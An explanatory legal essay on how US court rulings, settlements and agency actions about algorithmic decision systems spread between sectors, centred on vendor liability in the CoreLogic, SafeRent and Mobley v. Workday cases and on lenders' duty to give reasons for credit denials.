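# How legal precedents on AI spread across sectors and jurisdictions

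## What counts as a precedent when an algorithm is involved

A legal precedent is a past decision that later decision-makers follow or borrow from. Lawyers usually use the word for court rulings, but here it also covers settlements and the orders of government agencies, because companies often settle disputes about algorithms before a judge has ruled on them. Banks use software to score borrowers, landlords to screen tenants, employers to sort job applicants, and health insurers to predict how much care a patient will need. People turned down by these systems sometimes sue, and sometimes a regulator or a state attorney general (a state's chief legal officer) takes up the complaint. Any resulting decision is about one company and one system. How far it reaches depends first on whether it is a court ruling, a settlement or an agency order.

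### Six kinds of decision, from strongest to weakest

The United States is a common law country, so its judges give weight to earlier rulings on the same question. *Which Court Is Binding?* (Wayne, Painter and Mayer, 2025) distinguishes between binding authority, a ruling that a lower court must follow, and persuasive authority, a ruling that a court may follow if it finds the reasoning convincing.

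An appellate ruling has the most force. The federal system has 94 district courts, which hold trials, 12 regional courts of appeals above them, and the Supreme Court at the top. A court of appeals binds only the district courts in its own territory, so a district judge in North Carolina must follow the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit but is free to disagree with the Sixth. State courts are separate, and a federal appeals court cannot bind them even inside its own territory. This separation matters for AI because lending and hiring discrimination claims rest largely on federal statutes, while claims for negligence or a defective product rest mostly on state law. A court of appeals can overturn its own earlier ruling, but it needs a reason beyond disagreeing with it. Wayne and colleagues list developments since the decision among the reasons the Supreme Court accepts, which leaves some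 room to overturn a ruling when the technology has changed.

The next type of decision is a trial court's ruling on an early motion. A company facing a lawsuit often files a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case before anyone has gathered evidence. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would add up to a violation of the law. If so, the claim may proceed, but nobody has proved anything yet. The ruling binds only the parties. The U.S. Supreme Court said in a footnote to *Camreta v. Greene* (2011) that a federal trial judge's decision is not binding on other judges, "or even upon the same judge in a different case".

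In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal trial court allowed negligence claims against a chatbot developer to proceed. The judge only declined to end that case early, and other judges remained free to see the issue differently. *America's AI Rules Are Being Written in Courtrooms* (Jamison and Chelle, 2026) therefore overstates the decision when it claims that the ruling "made clear that courts will examine AI systems as products".

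A jury verdict is a weaker precedent than an early ruling, because jurors decide what happened and give no legal reasons for a later judge to adopt. It affects the parties far more, since it can cost the loser a great deal of money. The jury's finding can still matter in later cases, because a doctrine called issue preclusion sometimes lets a judge hold a losing company to it in a suit brought by someone else.

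A consent order is a settlement with a government agency that binds the company that signs it. The IAPP's *Guide to FTC Privacy Enforcement* (2017) describes the process at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency. A majority of the commissioners approves the proposed agreement, the public has thirty days to comment, and the order then becomes final and enforceable. The company does not have to admit wrongdoing, and it tends to get milder terms than if it had fought and lost. A consent order is therefore good evidence of what an agency wanted and a company would accept, but poor evidence of what a court would have decided. The same is true of court-approved settlements with agencies. *EEOC v. iTutorGroup*, over a hiring system that screened out older applicants, ended in such a settlement. Jamison and Chelle take it to mean that employers remain responsible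 for their software, and they may well be right, but the settlement did not decide that legal question.

A private settlement is a contract that binds those who sign it. In a class action, where a few people sue on behalf of many, a judge must approve the terms as fair, and the settlement then also binds class members who did not opt out. The judge's approval does not decide whether the defendant broke the law. Many private settlements are confidential, so a later court may never learn what the defendant agreed to.

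Guidance, an agency's published reading of a law, carries the least legal weight. In *Perez v. Mortg. Bankers Ass'n* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that interpretive rules, one kind of guidance, "do not have the force and effect of law". The Department of Labor had changed its mind about whether mortgage-loan officers were owed overtime, and the Court held that an agency may reverse such a reading without first asking for public comment. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, notes that an agency must put a binding regulation through public notice and comment, while it can issue guidance much faster. Critics complain that agencies use the faster route to effectively change the law.

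This ranking reflects legal force, which does not always match influence. Guidance from an agency with the power to sue can change a whole industry's conduct in a month, while an appellate ruling on a narrow point may have little effect.

### Old statutes and no general AI law

Most of the statutes that courts apply to algorithms are much older than today's systems. They regulate decisions about people in particular sectors, and they usually apply the same way whether a clerk or a model made the decision.

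| Sector | Main laws | What they forbid | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Equal Credit Opportunity Act (1974) | Discrimination against credit applicants on grounds such as race, sex or age; refusing credit without an adverse action notice (a statement of the reasons) | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, FTC, bank regulators, Justice Department; applicants can sue |
| Housing | Fair Housing Act (1968) | Discrimination in selling, renting or financing homes on grounds such as race, religion or disability | Department of Housing and Urban Development, Justice Department; individuals can sue |
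| Employment | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (1964), Age Discrimination in Employment Act (1967), Americans with Disabilities Act (1990) | Discrimination in hiring, pay and dismissal on the grounds each law lists | Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), Justice Department; workers and applicants can sue |
| Health insurance | Employee Retirement Income Security Act (1974) for employers' plans; Medicare rules for private Medicare plans; state insurance law | Refusing care that the plan's terms or Medicare's coverage rules promise | Labor Department, Medicare's federal administrators, state insurance commissioners; patients can sue, within limits |
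| Consumer protection | FTC Act, section 5; state consumer protection laws | Unfair or deceptive business practices | FTC for the federal act; state attorneys general, and often consumers, for state laws |

The last row applies most broadly because the FTC Act's test for an unfair practice isn't tied to an industry or a technology. The test, which Antitrust Law Developments' *Civil Government Enforcement* reproduces, depends on whether the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, whether consumers could reasonably have avoided that injury, and whether benefits to consumers or competition outweigh it. The health insurance row is the most complicated, partly because of preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The 1974 act blocks many state-law claims against employers' health plans, so two patients with the same insurer and the same refusal may have quite different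 rights.

A general AI statute would apply across these rows, as the European Union's AI Act does by sorting uses of AI according to risk. The United States has no such statute, partly by choice. Jamison and Chelle describe US policymakers as preferring a lighter touch than Europe's, with companies, investors and consumers shaping the technology. Congress could also fall back on existing regulators and laws in each sector. Among the bills that did not pass, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 would have required large companies to assess the effects of their automated decisions on people. Critics complained that it left out smaller firms and government agencies, and that wording such as "to the extent possible" would make it hard to enforce. In May 2026 Jamison and Chelle wrote that Congress had "yet to act", while every state had considered AI legislation and only a few bills had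 become law.

Courts fill the gap in other countries too. *Beyond Regulation* (Assunção, 2025) collects 500 AI cases from 39 jurisdictions, though the largest group concerns AI in the legal profession.

Precedents spread less easily where there are only sector laws. A precedent binds only on the question of law it decided, so a ruling on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not bind a court applying Title VII, even if the same software scored both the borrower and the job applicant. Each statute also has its own rules on who can be liable, so courts have to decide separately under each one whether it covers the vendor (the company that supplies the system) as well as the deployer (the organisation that uses it on people).

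Judges can still apply reasoning about one statute to another, as they did before disputes over AI. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Title VII forbids hiring requirements that disproportionately exclude Black workers and have no real connection to the job, even without proof of intent to discriminate. Lawyers call this disparate impact. In 2015 the Court relied on *Griggs* when it held that the Fair Housing Act also allows disparate impact claims. The later opinion cites the earlier one, so anyone can trace how an employment precedent came to apply to housing.

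### What researchers have learned about how law spreads

Political scientists call the spread of a policy from one government to another policy diffusion. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) gives four explanations for it. Learning means adopting a policy because it has worked elsewhere. Competition means responding to the economic effects of a neighbour's choice. For example, a city may hold off on banning smoking in restaurants for fear that diners will drive to the next town. Imitation means copying another government to look like it, regardless of what the policy does. In the paper's example, a child who avoids a hot burner after watching someone touch it has learned, while a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did is imitating. Coercion is pressure from another government, often a higher one that attaches conditions to funding or overrides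 local law.

To tell these apart, Shipan and Volden studied three kinds of antismoking law in the 675 largest US cities from 1975 to 2000, and estimated what raised or lowered the odds that a city would pass one in a given year. They had no direct measure of learning, so they used the share of the state's population living in other cities that already had the law, reasoning that a city can learn more from a policy that more places have tried. A ten-point rise in that share went with 49% higher odds. A city whose nearest bigger neighbour had the law was three times as likely to pass its own. To measure competition, they used the relative number of people nearby without the law, and a one-standard-deviation increase in it went with 33% lower odds. State laws that preempted local rules had the largest effect, lowering the odds by 94%, while ordinary state smoking laws lowered them by 26%.

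Those figures come from testing each explanation by itself. When the two researchers put all four into one model, the imitation effect shrank to less than half its size. A city whose bigger neighbour had adopted then had roughly 1.6 times the odds of adopting too, instead of three times. Much of what had looked like copying was learning. The imitation effect also faded within about two years, while learning and competition lasted. So even with thousands of observations, we can infer rather little about why B did the same as A from the fact that it did so shortly afterwards, and with two court cases we can infer even less.

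Canon and Baum (1981), in *Patterns of Adoption of Tort Law Innovations*, traced 23 new doctrines in tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) through the state courts between 1876 and 1975. They concluded that judicial doctrines spread very differently from legislation, and a major reason they gave was that courts, unlike legislatures, can innovate only when litigants bring them cases. Courts in more populous states innovated more, which they attributed to more litigation. They also found little sign that doctrines spread region by region.

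Later work has not confirmed that last finding. Lutz's *Regional Leaders in the Diffusion of Tort Innovations among the American States* looked at eight tort doctrines and found clear regional leaders, some of which had not been early adopters. Harris's *Ecology and Culture in the Communication of Precedent Among State Supreme Courts* (1985) counted more than 18,000 citations from one state's supreme court to another's between 1870 and 1970. Courts cited each other more where people had migrated between the two states, and after 1940 migration was the strongest predictor. Similar levels of population, urbanisation or industry made no difference. The studies measure different things, though, since a court can cite its neighbour constantly and still be slow to adopt its neighbour's new doctrine.

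*The Transmission of Legal Precedent* (Caldeira, 1985) found that citation between two state supreme courts depends on both their relationship and the qualities of the cited court. Distance, cultural ties and a shared series of printed law reports all played a part, but the characteristics of the cited court mattered especially. *The Transmission of Legal Precedent among State Supreme Courts* (Hinkle and Nelson, 2016) studied the same question using every citation in every decision of the state high courts in 2010, when distance no longer made an opinion hard to find. Proximity and prestige still increased citation.

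The most useful of these studies for AI disputes concerns employment. For most of the twentieth century an American employer could dismiss a worker for any reason or none. State courts began adopting exceptions in the late 1970s, and *The Structure of American Legal Institutions and the Diffusion of Wrongful-Discharge Laws* (2008) analyses their spread up to 1999. It found that rulings from states in the same federal circuit generally had more influence than rulings from neighbouring states. This was surprising because the question was one of state law, state courts usually decided it, and no rule required those courts to pay attention to one another. Bird and Smythe's *Legal Precedents, Judicial Discretion, and the Diffusion of the Strict Liability Rule* found the same pattern in product liability between 1962 and 1987. One plausible reason is professional contact, since federal judges often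 attend the meetings of the state bar associations in their circuit.

The wrongful-discharge study also breaks the process into steps. A dismissed worker hears that someone elsewhere has won and decides to complain. A lawyer weighing whether the case can survive an early challenge sees the out-of-state ruling and takes the case. A judge then reads the precedent and decides whether it is persuasive. So a ruling with no binding force can have a large effect at the first two steps. For AI, this effect probably matters more than the formal ranking, because other lawyers learn from a refused motion to dismiss that a theory can survive an early challenge.

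There is no hierarchy of courts across national borders, and scholars call law borrowed from another country a legal transplant. Watson (1974), in *Legal Transplants*, argued that societies mostly borrow their laws, so most law operates somewhere quite unlike the place that produced it. Pierre Legrand, a comparative lawyer, denied that a transplant is possible. Graziadei (2006), in *Comparative Law as the Study of Transplants and Receptions*, gives an example that supports both views. Napoleon's armies carried the French civil code of 1804 across Europe, and after his defeat several countries kept it or enacted a close translation. French courts later built a broad system of strict liability (liability without fault) on one unpromising article about damage that things cause. Italian and Dutch courts did not, although their codes contained much the same text.

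### A test for saying that a decision has spread

With so many ways of being wrong about influence, a claim that one decision led to another needs a link that an outsider can check. Four kinds will do:

- The later decision, or the complaint or law behind it, cites the earlier one. This proves that somebody knew of it. It does not prove that the outcome turned on it, since, as Harris notes, judges may add citations to support a conclusion they have already reached.
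- The later text copies the earlier wording. Again the link is certain and the effect is not, as the French code shows.
- The same lawyers or advocacy groups worked on both cases. This catches the spread that happens before any judge writes an opinion, at the point where someone decides to sue.
- The same regulator made both decisions. An agency that takes the terms of one consent order into a new industry needs no court to carry them for it.

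Two decisions can resemble each other without one being a precedent for the other. If a judge in a lending case and a judge in a hiring case both refuse to let a company blame its software, the second may have followed the first. It is just as likely that each applied the much older principle that a business answers for the tools it uses, without having heard of the other's decision. When none of the four links is present, it is safer to assume that the decisions are independent.

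## Vendor liability, from tenant screening to hiring

Landlords and employers usually buy their screening software from a vendor. When an applicant is rejected, the landlord or employer can say it trusted the product, and the vendor can say its customer made the decision. Applicants in the United States have asked courts to hold the vendor responsible, first over apartments and then over jobs. The court papers contain little evidence that housing precedents spread to hiring, although early rulings in the two sectors came out much the same way.

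### Two lawsuits over tenant screening

In April 2016 Carmen Arroyo asked to move to a bigger apartment in her building in Windham, Connecticut, so that her son Mikhail could live with her. An accident had left him severely disabled. The building's manager, WinnResidential, checked him with CrimSAFE, a program from the vendor CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions. CrimSAFE searches criminal records and reports those that match the landlord's settings. It returned "Record(s) Found", and WinnResidential refused him. The record was a shoplifting charge that had never led to a conviction. A Pennsylvania court withdrew the charge in 2017, and WinnResidential let him move in that June.

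Arroyo and a nonprofit, the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, sued CoreLogic in 2018. They brought a disparate impact claim under the Fair Housing Act, arguing that screening on criminal records disproportionately shut out Hispanic and Black applicants. CoreLogic replied that its customers set the criteria. In 2020 the trial court declined to decide the case for either side without a trial. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, which summarises that ruling, the judge pointed to choices that CoreLogic itself had made. CrimSAFE let landlords exclude people whom no court had convicted. It also sorted offences into fixed categories, so a landlord who wanted to exclude vandals also had to exclude people involved in certain traffic accidents. The judge thought a reasonable factfinder could hold that CoreLogic had caused the denial of housing. Because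 both sides had gathered evidence by then, this was a stronger result than surviving a motion to dismiss, but it was not a finding of liability.

CoreLogic won the housing claims at trial. In July 2023, after ten days of evidence, the court found that CrimSAFE matched applicants with data and that the landlord controlled every decision. It concluded that CoreLogic was not subject to the Fair Housing Act.

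Six days later, a federal judge in Massachusetts let a similar claim go ahead in *Louis v. SafeRent*. Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, had lost an apartment after getting a low SafeRent Score. The score counted credit history and debts but not the voucher, which would have paid most of her rent. SafeRent argued that landlords made the decisions, but the judge held that the applicants had alleged enough for their disparate impact claims to proceed against the vendor. The parties settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million, with no admission of wrongdoing, and SafeRent agreed not to score applicants with vouchers for five years unless an outside expert had validated the score. The Justice Department was not a party to this private class action, but it had filed a statement of interest, a brief giving the government's view of the law.

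The two housing cases are connected because SafeRent is the new name of the company that Arroyo sued, and the law firm Cohen Milstein represented applicants in both.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. From 2017 he applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday, whose software collects and screens applications on employers' own websites. All of them turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, 55 minutes after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

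Unlike the Fair Housing Act, the employment statutes list who can be liable, so Mobley's case required Workday to count as an "employer" or an "employment agency". In January 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, dismissed the complaint because it gave too little detail to show that Workday was an employment agency, but she let Mobley amend it. According to the law firm Seyfarth, she also said he could potentially present Workday as an employer's agent or an indirect employer. He added both theories in February.

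The EEOC, which enforces these statutes, then supported Mobley on all three theories in its *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2024). The brief mostly addressed the employment agency theory. The EEOC argued that agencies have always reviewed candidates, judged who is suitable and passed some of them on, and that Workday's software allegedly did the same by more sophisticated means. It took no position on whether Mobley's allegations were true.

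In the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Lin permanently dismissed the theory the EEOC had argued at greatest length, that Workday was an employment agency. The statutes define an employment agency as someone who regularly undertakes to "procure" employees, and she read "procure" as finding them. Mobley had found the jobs himself, on sites such as LinkedIn, and encountered Workday's software only after deciding to apply.

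Judge Lin accepted the agent theory. Each statute defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and appeals courts elsewhere had held that an outside company becomes an agent when the employer delegates to it a function that employers traditionally perform. In one of those cases, *Spirt* (1982), an outside company ran an employer's pension benefits and used mortality tables that gave men higher payments. The judges in *Spirt* looked at the job the employer had delegated, not at how the company calculated the payments. Judge Lin reasoned that a vendor that rejects applicants is also doing an employer's job, whether a person or a program does the rejecting. If software were treated differently, the company in *Spirt* could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that paid women less.

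She also tested Workday's position with a hypothetical. Suppose a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it don't know this. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. In this case, nobody would be liable for it unless the law covered the vendor.

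Workday's best authority was *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), in which the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind Judge Lin, held that individual supervisors cannot be sued as agents. Lin distinguished the case because the Ninth Circuit had wanted to protect people with limited resources, and Workday was not an individual with limited resources. The Ninth Circuit had also thought that suing supervisors was redundant because employers already control their staff closely, but Mobley had not alleged that Workday's customers controlled it closely.

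### The spreadsheet line

The order would have alarmed the software industry if it had treated every product used in hiring as an agent. Workday had raised this worry, arguing that someone who calculates their taxes in Excel does not make Microsoft a tax preparer. The EEOC replied that Excel does not decide anything about the user's taxes. It added that, under a 1985 Internal Revenue Service ruling, a supplier of tax software can be a tax preparer if the program goes beyond "mere mechanical assistance".

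Judge Lin instead used the spreadsheet as a contrast to Workday's tools. If an employer used one to sort applicants by date of birth and then rejected everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker would not be an agent, because its product takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Neither would the provider of the email service that sent the rejections. Workday was different because its tools allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others, and were "not simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth".

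The test depends on where the criteria came from and hardly at all on how sophisticated the software is. On this reasoning, a very complicated program that applied only the employer's own rules would be treated like a spreadsheet, while a crude rule that the vendor wrote and the employer never saw would not.

Mobley needed little evidence to get past the motion to dismiss, and he had no statistics on who got hired. Judge Lin reasoned that a hundred rejections from employers in different industries had Workday in common, and that the overnight emails suggested automation. Together with his allegations about biased training data, this made a disparate impact plausible. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because nothing suggested that Workday meant its tools to discriminate.

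### A collective, and a number that is easy to misread

In the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Lin allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of a much larger group of people, those aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". The only consequence of preliminary certification is that the court approves a notice inviting people to join. Workday can later ask her to break up the group.

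Workday objected that nobody could belong to the group because the company makes no recommendations. Judge Lin responded by citing Workday's own statements. Its website advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations", and it had explained in response to written questions that a feature called Candidate Skills Match grades how well an applicant's skills fit a job, from "strong" down to "low". She also applied the spreadsheet distinction to the group's membership, excluding anyone whom Workday's software screened out using only the employer's criteria. She postponed deciding whether any disparity came from employers' preferences rather than Workday's algorithms.

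Workday argued that the group was too big, telling the court that "1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday" over the period. One person can account for hundreds of those applications, and the total may include rejections that employers made themselves, without AI. Judge Lin called the figure a rough estimate that ignored the limits in the definition of the group. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), an essay in the Stanford Law Review's online edition, gives it as 1.1 billion applications processed, rather than rejected.

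Two months later she added features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought in 2024. Workday had objected that HiredScore was a separate product on separate technology. Chang explains that the decision at this stage depended on whether the software scored or ranked applicants, regardless of the code behind it.

In March 2026, according to HR Dive, Judge Lin let the applicants' age claim proceed but dismissed certain claims under California law, with permission to amend them. In June she allowed the amended California claims to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that the new complaint described Workday as designing and running its tools from its California headquarters. Judge Lin held that applying California law to conduct inside California does not extend it beyond the state's borders, wherever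 the applicant lives. The ruling only lets the claims proceed, but if its reasoning holds, one state's employment law could protect applicants across the country because the vendor is based in that state.

Workday also argued that it could be liable as an agent only if an employer was liable too. Judge Lin rejected this argument in the June ruling. Relying on *Raines*, a 2023 California Supreme Court decision, she held that an agent is directly liable for its own part in activities that California's employment law regulates.

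In July 2026, Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* page reported that the judge had refused to let Workday appeal immediately to the Ninth Circuit. Workday wanted that court to decide whether job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, so an early appeal might not have settled the agent theory.

### No citations from housing to hiring

The July 2024 ruling in Mobley came a year after the SafeRent ruling and four years after the first CoreLogic ruling, and all three let a claim against a screening vendor continue. But Judge Lin's order in Mobley cites no housing cases. The cases she cites on agents are employment and benefits cases from the 1970s to the 1990s, some of which the EEOC had also cited.

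The EEOC's brief cites one housing case, *Roommates.com* (2008), and does not cite CoreLogic or SafeRent. In *Roommates.com*, the Ninth Circuit denied a roommate-matching website immunity under Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, where the site's own design contributed to the alleged discrimination. The EEOC argued that Workday should likewise answer for its own design. The argument does borrow from housing law, but Workday had not claimed immunity and Judge Lin did not take it up.

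The federal government's filings link the cases more weakly. The Justice Department supported the applicants in SafeRent in January 2023 and, jointly with the Department of Housing and Urban Development, in the CoreLogic appeal in November 2023. A different agency, the EEOC, supported Mobley in the hiring case in April 2024. Although the Justice Department filed in both housing cases, its CoreLogic brief does not cite the SafeRent ruling, which was then four months old.

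The arguments in the briefs are still very similar. The Department of Justice compared a tenant screening report to home insurance. Courts had held that insurers can make housing unavailable even though they don't sell it, because lenders will not lend without a policy. The EEOC compared Workday to a hospital that had barred a male nurse from female patients who wanted to hire him. The hospital was not his employer, but it controlled his access to the work. In both briefs the government argued that whoever controls access to housing or work can be liable without making the final decision.

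That similarity probably reflects the shared roots of American civil rights law. A lawyer in a hiring case would also have good reason not to cite the housing rulings. The Fair Housing Act does not require a defendant to be an "employer", so those rulings could not show that a vendor was one. The Justice Department's brief drew this contrast between the two laws, quoting a judge's earlier dissent.

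### The Second Circuit's ruling on cause

The housing cases reached an appeals court with the Second Circuit's *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions*, decided February 20, 2026. Three judges rejected the trial court's view that the Fair Housing Act doesn't cover a defendant like CoreLogic. Besides refusals to rent, the act covers conduct that would "otherwise make unavailable or deny" a home, which is a test of results. Courts had already applied those words to banks, insurers and local governments. The judges also saw a sign that Congress expected the act to cover the use of criminal records, because the exemption it added in 1988 for people convicted of making or distributing drugs would otherwise be pointless.

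CoreLogic won anyway, on causation. A plaintiff has to show proximate cause, a sufficiently direct connection between the defendant's conduct and the harm. Under the Supreme Court's reading of the act, foreseeable harm isn't enough, and liability generally stops at the first step after the defendant's conduct. The judges found several steps between CoreLogic supplying the program and the refusal. WinnResidential chose which records CrimSAFE would look for, who could see the details, what message came with a result and whether to investigate, and it made the final decision.

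Arroyo argued that it should be enough that CrimSAFE made housing harder to get. The court answered that countless things do so, and the act does not cover them all. She also said CoreLogic could have limited what landlords could search for, but federal law lets it report charges less than seven years old. The on-site staff never saw Mikhail's record because WinnResidential hid such details from them, concerned that commissions might influence leasing agents. CrimSAFE's message to the staff also included an instruction to verify whether the record was relevant.

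This is persuasive on the facts of one refusal, but the causation analysis omits two facts that complicate it. CoreLogic had marketed CrimSAFE as freeing a landlord's staff from interpreting criminal records. When Arroyo complained to a state agency, WinnResidential said it did not know the facts behind the criminal findings because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports. The two companies therefore pointed to each other in separate proceedings.

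The court held that the fair housing centre had no right to sue, because a group can't create an injury by spending money to oppose a practice. The centre had tried to withdraw its claims five months after the oral argument, but the court refused, citing concerns in other courts about parties who drop appeals to shape precedent. That left only one man's application at issue. His record was for shoplifting, so his refusal had nothing to do with the grouping of vandals with people in traffic accidents, which had troubled the trial judge in 2020.

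### Would the same reasoning protect Workday?

The ruling is only persuasive authority for a court in California, and it concerned a different statute, but Workday could still cite it. The Supreme Court drew parts of its test for a direct connection from racketeering and antitrust cases, so the test is not specific to housing.

Workday could not use this argument to get the case dismissed on the complaint. CoreLogic also lost that argument in 2020, and won only after a trial established who made which decisions. The appeals court reviewed proximate cause as a finding of fact, which it could overturn only for clear error. It therefore did not hold that a screening vendor can never cause a refusal, and another judge could reach the opposite conclusion about another product. The two products compare as follows on the facts that mattered.

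| | CrimSAFE, as found at trial | Workday, where the facts are still in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the criteria | The landlord chose the type, severity and age of the offences, from CoreLogic's options | Mobley alleges that the AI learns its preferences from biased data; Workday says any disparity may come from employers |
| What the customer received | Matching records, if it wanted them, and a result based on its own settings | For one feature, a grade for how well the applicant fits the job |
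| Who refused the applicant | The landlord | Mobley alleges automatic rejections; Workday says they require some participation by the employer |
| Customer's ability to switch features off | The landlord controlled the settings | Workday says employers can disable or ignore the AI features |

If Mobley proves that the software rejected people before any recruiter saw their applications, the Second Circuit's reasoning hardly helps Workday, because the refusal is then the first step, with no recruiter's decision before it. The case is harder if a recruiter sees "fair" next to a name and passes over the applicant, because the recruiter then makes a decision, as WinnResidential did. But the Second Circuit stressed that the screening policies "did not originate with CoreLogic", whereas a grade that Workday's model produces by its own method does originate with Workday.

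Employment law also has its own doctrine, known as the cat's paw theory. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable when a biased supervisor's complaints lead a more senior manager to fire someone, even though the senior manager exercised judgment. Arroyo borrowed the theory for her housing case, so one citation does connect the two sectors, but it runs from employment to housing. It did not help the applicant, because the Second Circuit found that WinnResidential was not a "mere conduit" for CoreLogic. *Staub* would be a more familiar argument in Mobley's case, which is also about employment, though it concerned a supervisor's intentional bias and Judge Lin has dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination.

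Mobley's strongest reply may be to define the injury differently. In the 2025 order, Judge Lin described the harm as having to compete on unequal footing because of discriminatory recommendations. If that is the injury, it happens as soon as the software produces a skewed ranking, whatever the recruiter does next. However, the cases she cited for this description concerned whether a plaintiff could sue, and she noted that claims for damages might need more. The Second Circuit's answer to the "harder to obtain" argument would also count against this reply.

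On balance, the CoreLogic reasoning would not defeat Mobley's claim, but it could narrow it at trial. The applicants most at risk of losing their claims are those whose only link to Workday is a low grade that a recruiter might have ignored. Evidence of how often customers depart from the software's recommendations would settle the matter, and the Justice Department wanted the trial court to examine that kind of evidence in CoreLogic. If recruiters almost never depart from the recommendations, it will be difficult to argue that they exercised independent judgment.

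### Agency law as a foundation

Chang, a research fellow at New York University's law school, tries to give the agent theory firmer support. The EEOC has since withdrawn its guidance on AI in hiring, and Workday has argued that part of the case failed when the rule that courts should defer to agencies was overturned. Chang argues that the meaning of "agent" never depended on the EEOC. When Congress uses a common law term without defining it, courts give it its common law meaning. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of that law, defines an agent as someone who acts on another's behalf and subject to their control.

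Control is hard to show because an employer can't see how a proprietary model ranks people. Chang replies that the law requires only a right to control, even if the employer never uses it. An employer can cancel the contract, turn features off, audit the results or overrule them, while the vendor handles each decision. Chang calls this "Functional Control Inversion" and says it is the logic of Judge Lin's order, which slightly overstates the match. Lin relied on the statutes' wording and on the delegation of an employer's function, and did not cite the *Restatement*.

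The more control customers have, the more clearly the vendor is their agent, but the landlord's control over the settings and the final decision persuaded the Second Circuit that the landlord had caused the refusal. Chang does not address this tension, because the essay does not discuss CoreLogic. Conversely, Judge Lin avoided the *Miller* precedent partly because Workday did not seem to be under its customers' tight control. A plaintiff therefore needs a vendor whose customers could intervene but rarely do. Chang's own test comes close to this, because it depends on how much weight the software's output carries in practice. Under that test, a recommendation that recruiters can reject but almost never do counts as a decision by the vendor.

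Chang sees limits to the agent theory. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download is not an agent of the employer who installs it, because nobody delegated anything to the publisher. OpenAI was also not acting as an agent for a journalist who asked ChatGPT a question and judged the answer himself. Products that only make recommendations are harder to classify. When applicants sued one such vendor, Eightfold AI, in January 2026, their lawyers, who included former EEOC chair Jenny Yang, used the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California law instead of the agent theory.

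That choice could matter for how precedents spread. The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers reports on both tenants and job applicants, so an appeals court's reading of it in a housing case can bind lower courts in a hiring case without any need to argue by analogy. Arroyo had also sued under the Act and won a small award at trial. The Second Circuit reversed the award because her copy of a court certificate lacked a visible seal, a ground too narrow to affect lawsuits over hiring software.

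California has written the agent theory into its employment rules, which since October 2025 have defined an agent as someone who exercises "a function traditionally exercised by the employer", including through an automated system. Chang sees Judge Lin, the state's Civil Rights Council and Mobley's lawyers as three independent drafters who converged on this theory, but Mobley's lawyers were hardly independent, since they were writing for Judge Lin after she had ruled. The regulators' wording also has older sources. Judge Lin took almost the same phrase from a 1984 appeals court decision, *Williams v. City of Montgomery*, and the rule's mention of any other "FEHA-regulated activity", meaning activity covered by California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, echoes *Raines*. Given the timing, *Mobley* probably influenced the regulators, but the text alone cannot prove it.

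## Reasons and human review, from credit to hiring and health insurance

The lawsuit against Eightfold, which relies on a 1970 law about credit reports, is one of several attempts to extend an older duty to a new sector. Since 1976, American lenders have had to tell people why they refused them credit. Public bodies that cut someone's benefits have had to explain the cut and let the person contest it. Lawyers have tried to extend the lenders' duty to hiring and the public bodies' duty to private health insurance. Neither original law covers the new sector, so lawyers have had to use other laws, which give people different protections from those that borrowers and benefit claimants have.

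### What a lender must tell a rejected applicant

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give the applicant its reasons in an adverse action notice when it refuses credit, closes an account, worsens the terms or declines to raise a credit limit. Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules, requires the lender to state the specific principal reasons. A lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or scored too low.

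Suppose a car lender's model awards points on four factors and approves anyone who scores at least 515. An applicant who scores 448 is denied. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the lender can choose which reasons to report in several ways, one of which is to compare the applicant with people who only just passed.

| Factor | Average points of people who just passed | Her points | Difference |
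|---|---|---|---|
| Recent payments | 180 | 142 | −38 |
| Share of card limits in use | 150 | 126 | −24 |
| Newly opened accounts | 90 | 75 | −15 |
| Time in current job | 100 | 105 | +5 |

A lawful notice would tell her that she had paid bills late in recent months, was using too much of her card limits and had opened too many new accounts. The lender doesn't have to explain why new accounts count against her.

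A credit denial notice that said only "your score was below our minimum" would be unlawful. It would also be unlawful for the lender to give "insufficient income" as the reason because it seemed close enough on the checklist in a government sample form, when the model never scored the applicant's income. She might look for a better-paid job when she needed to pay down her credit cards.

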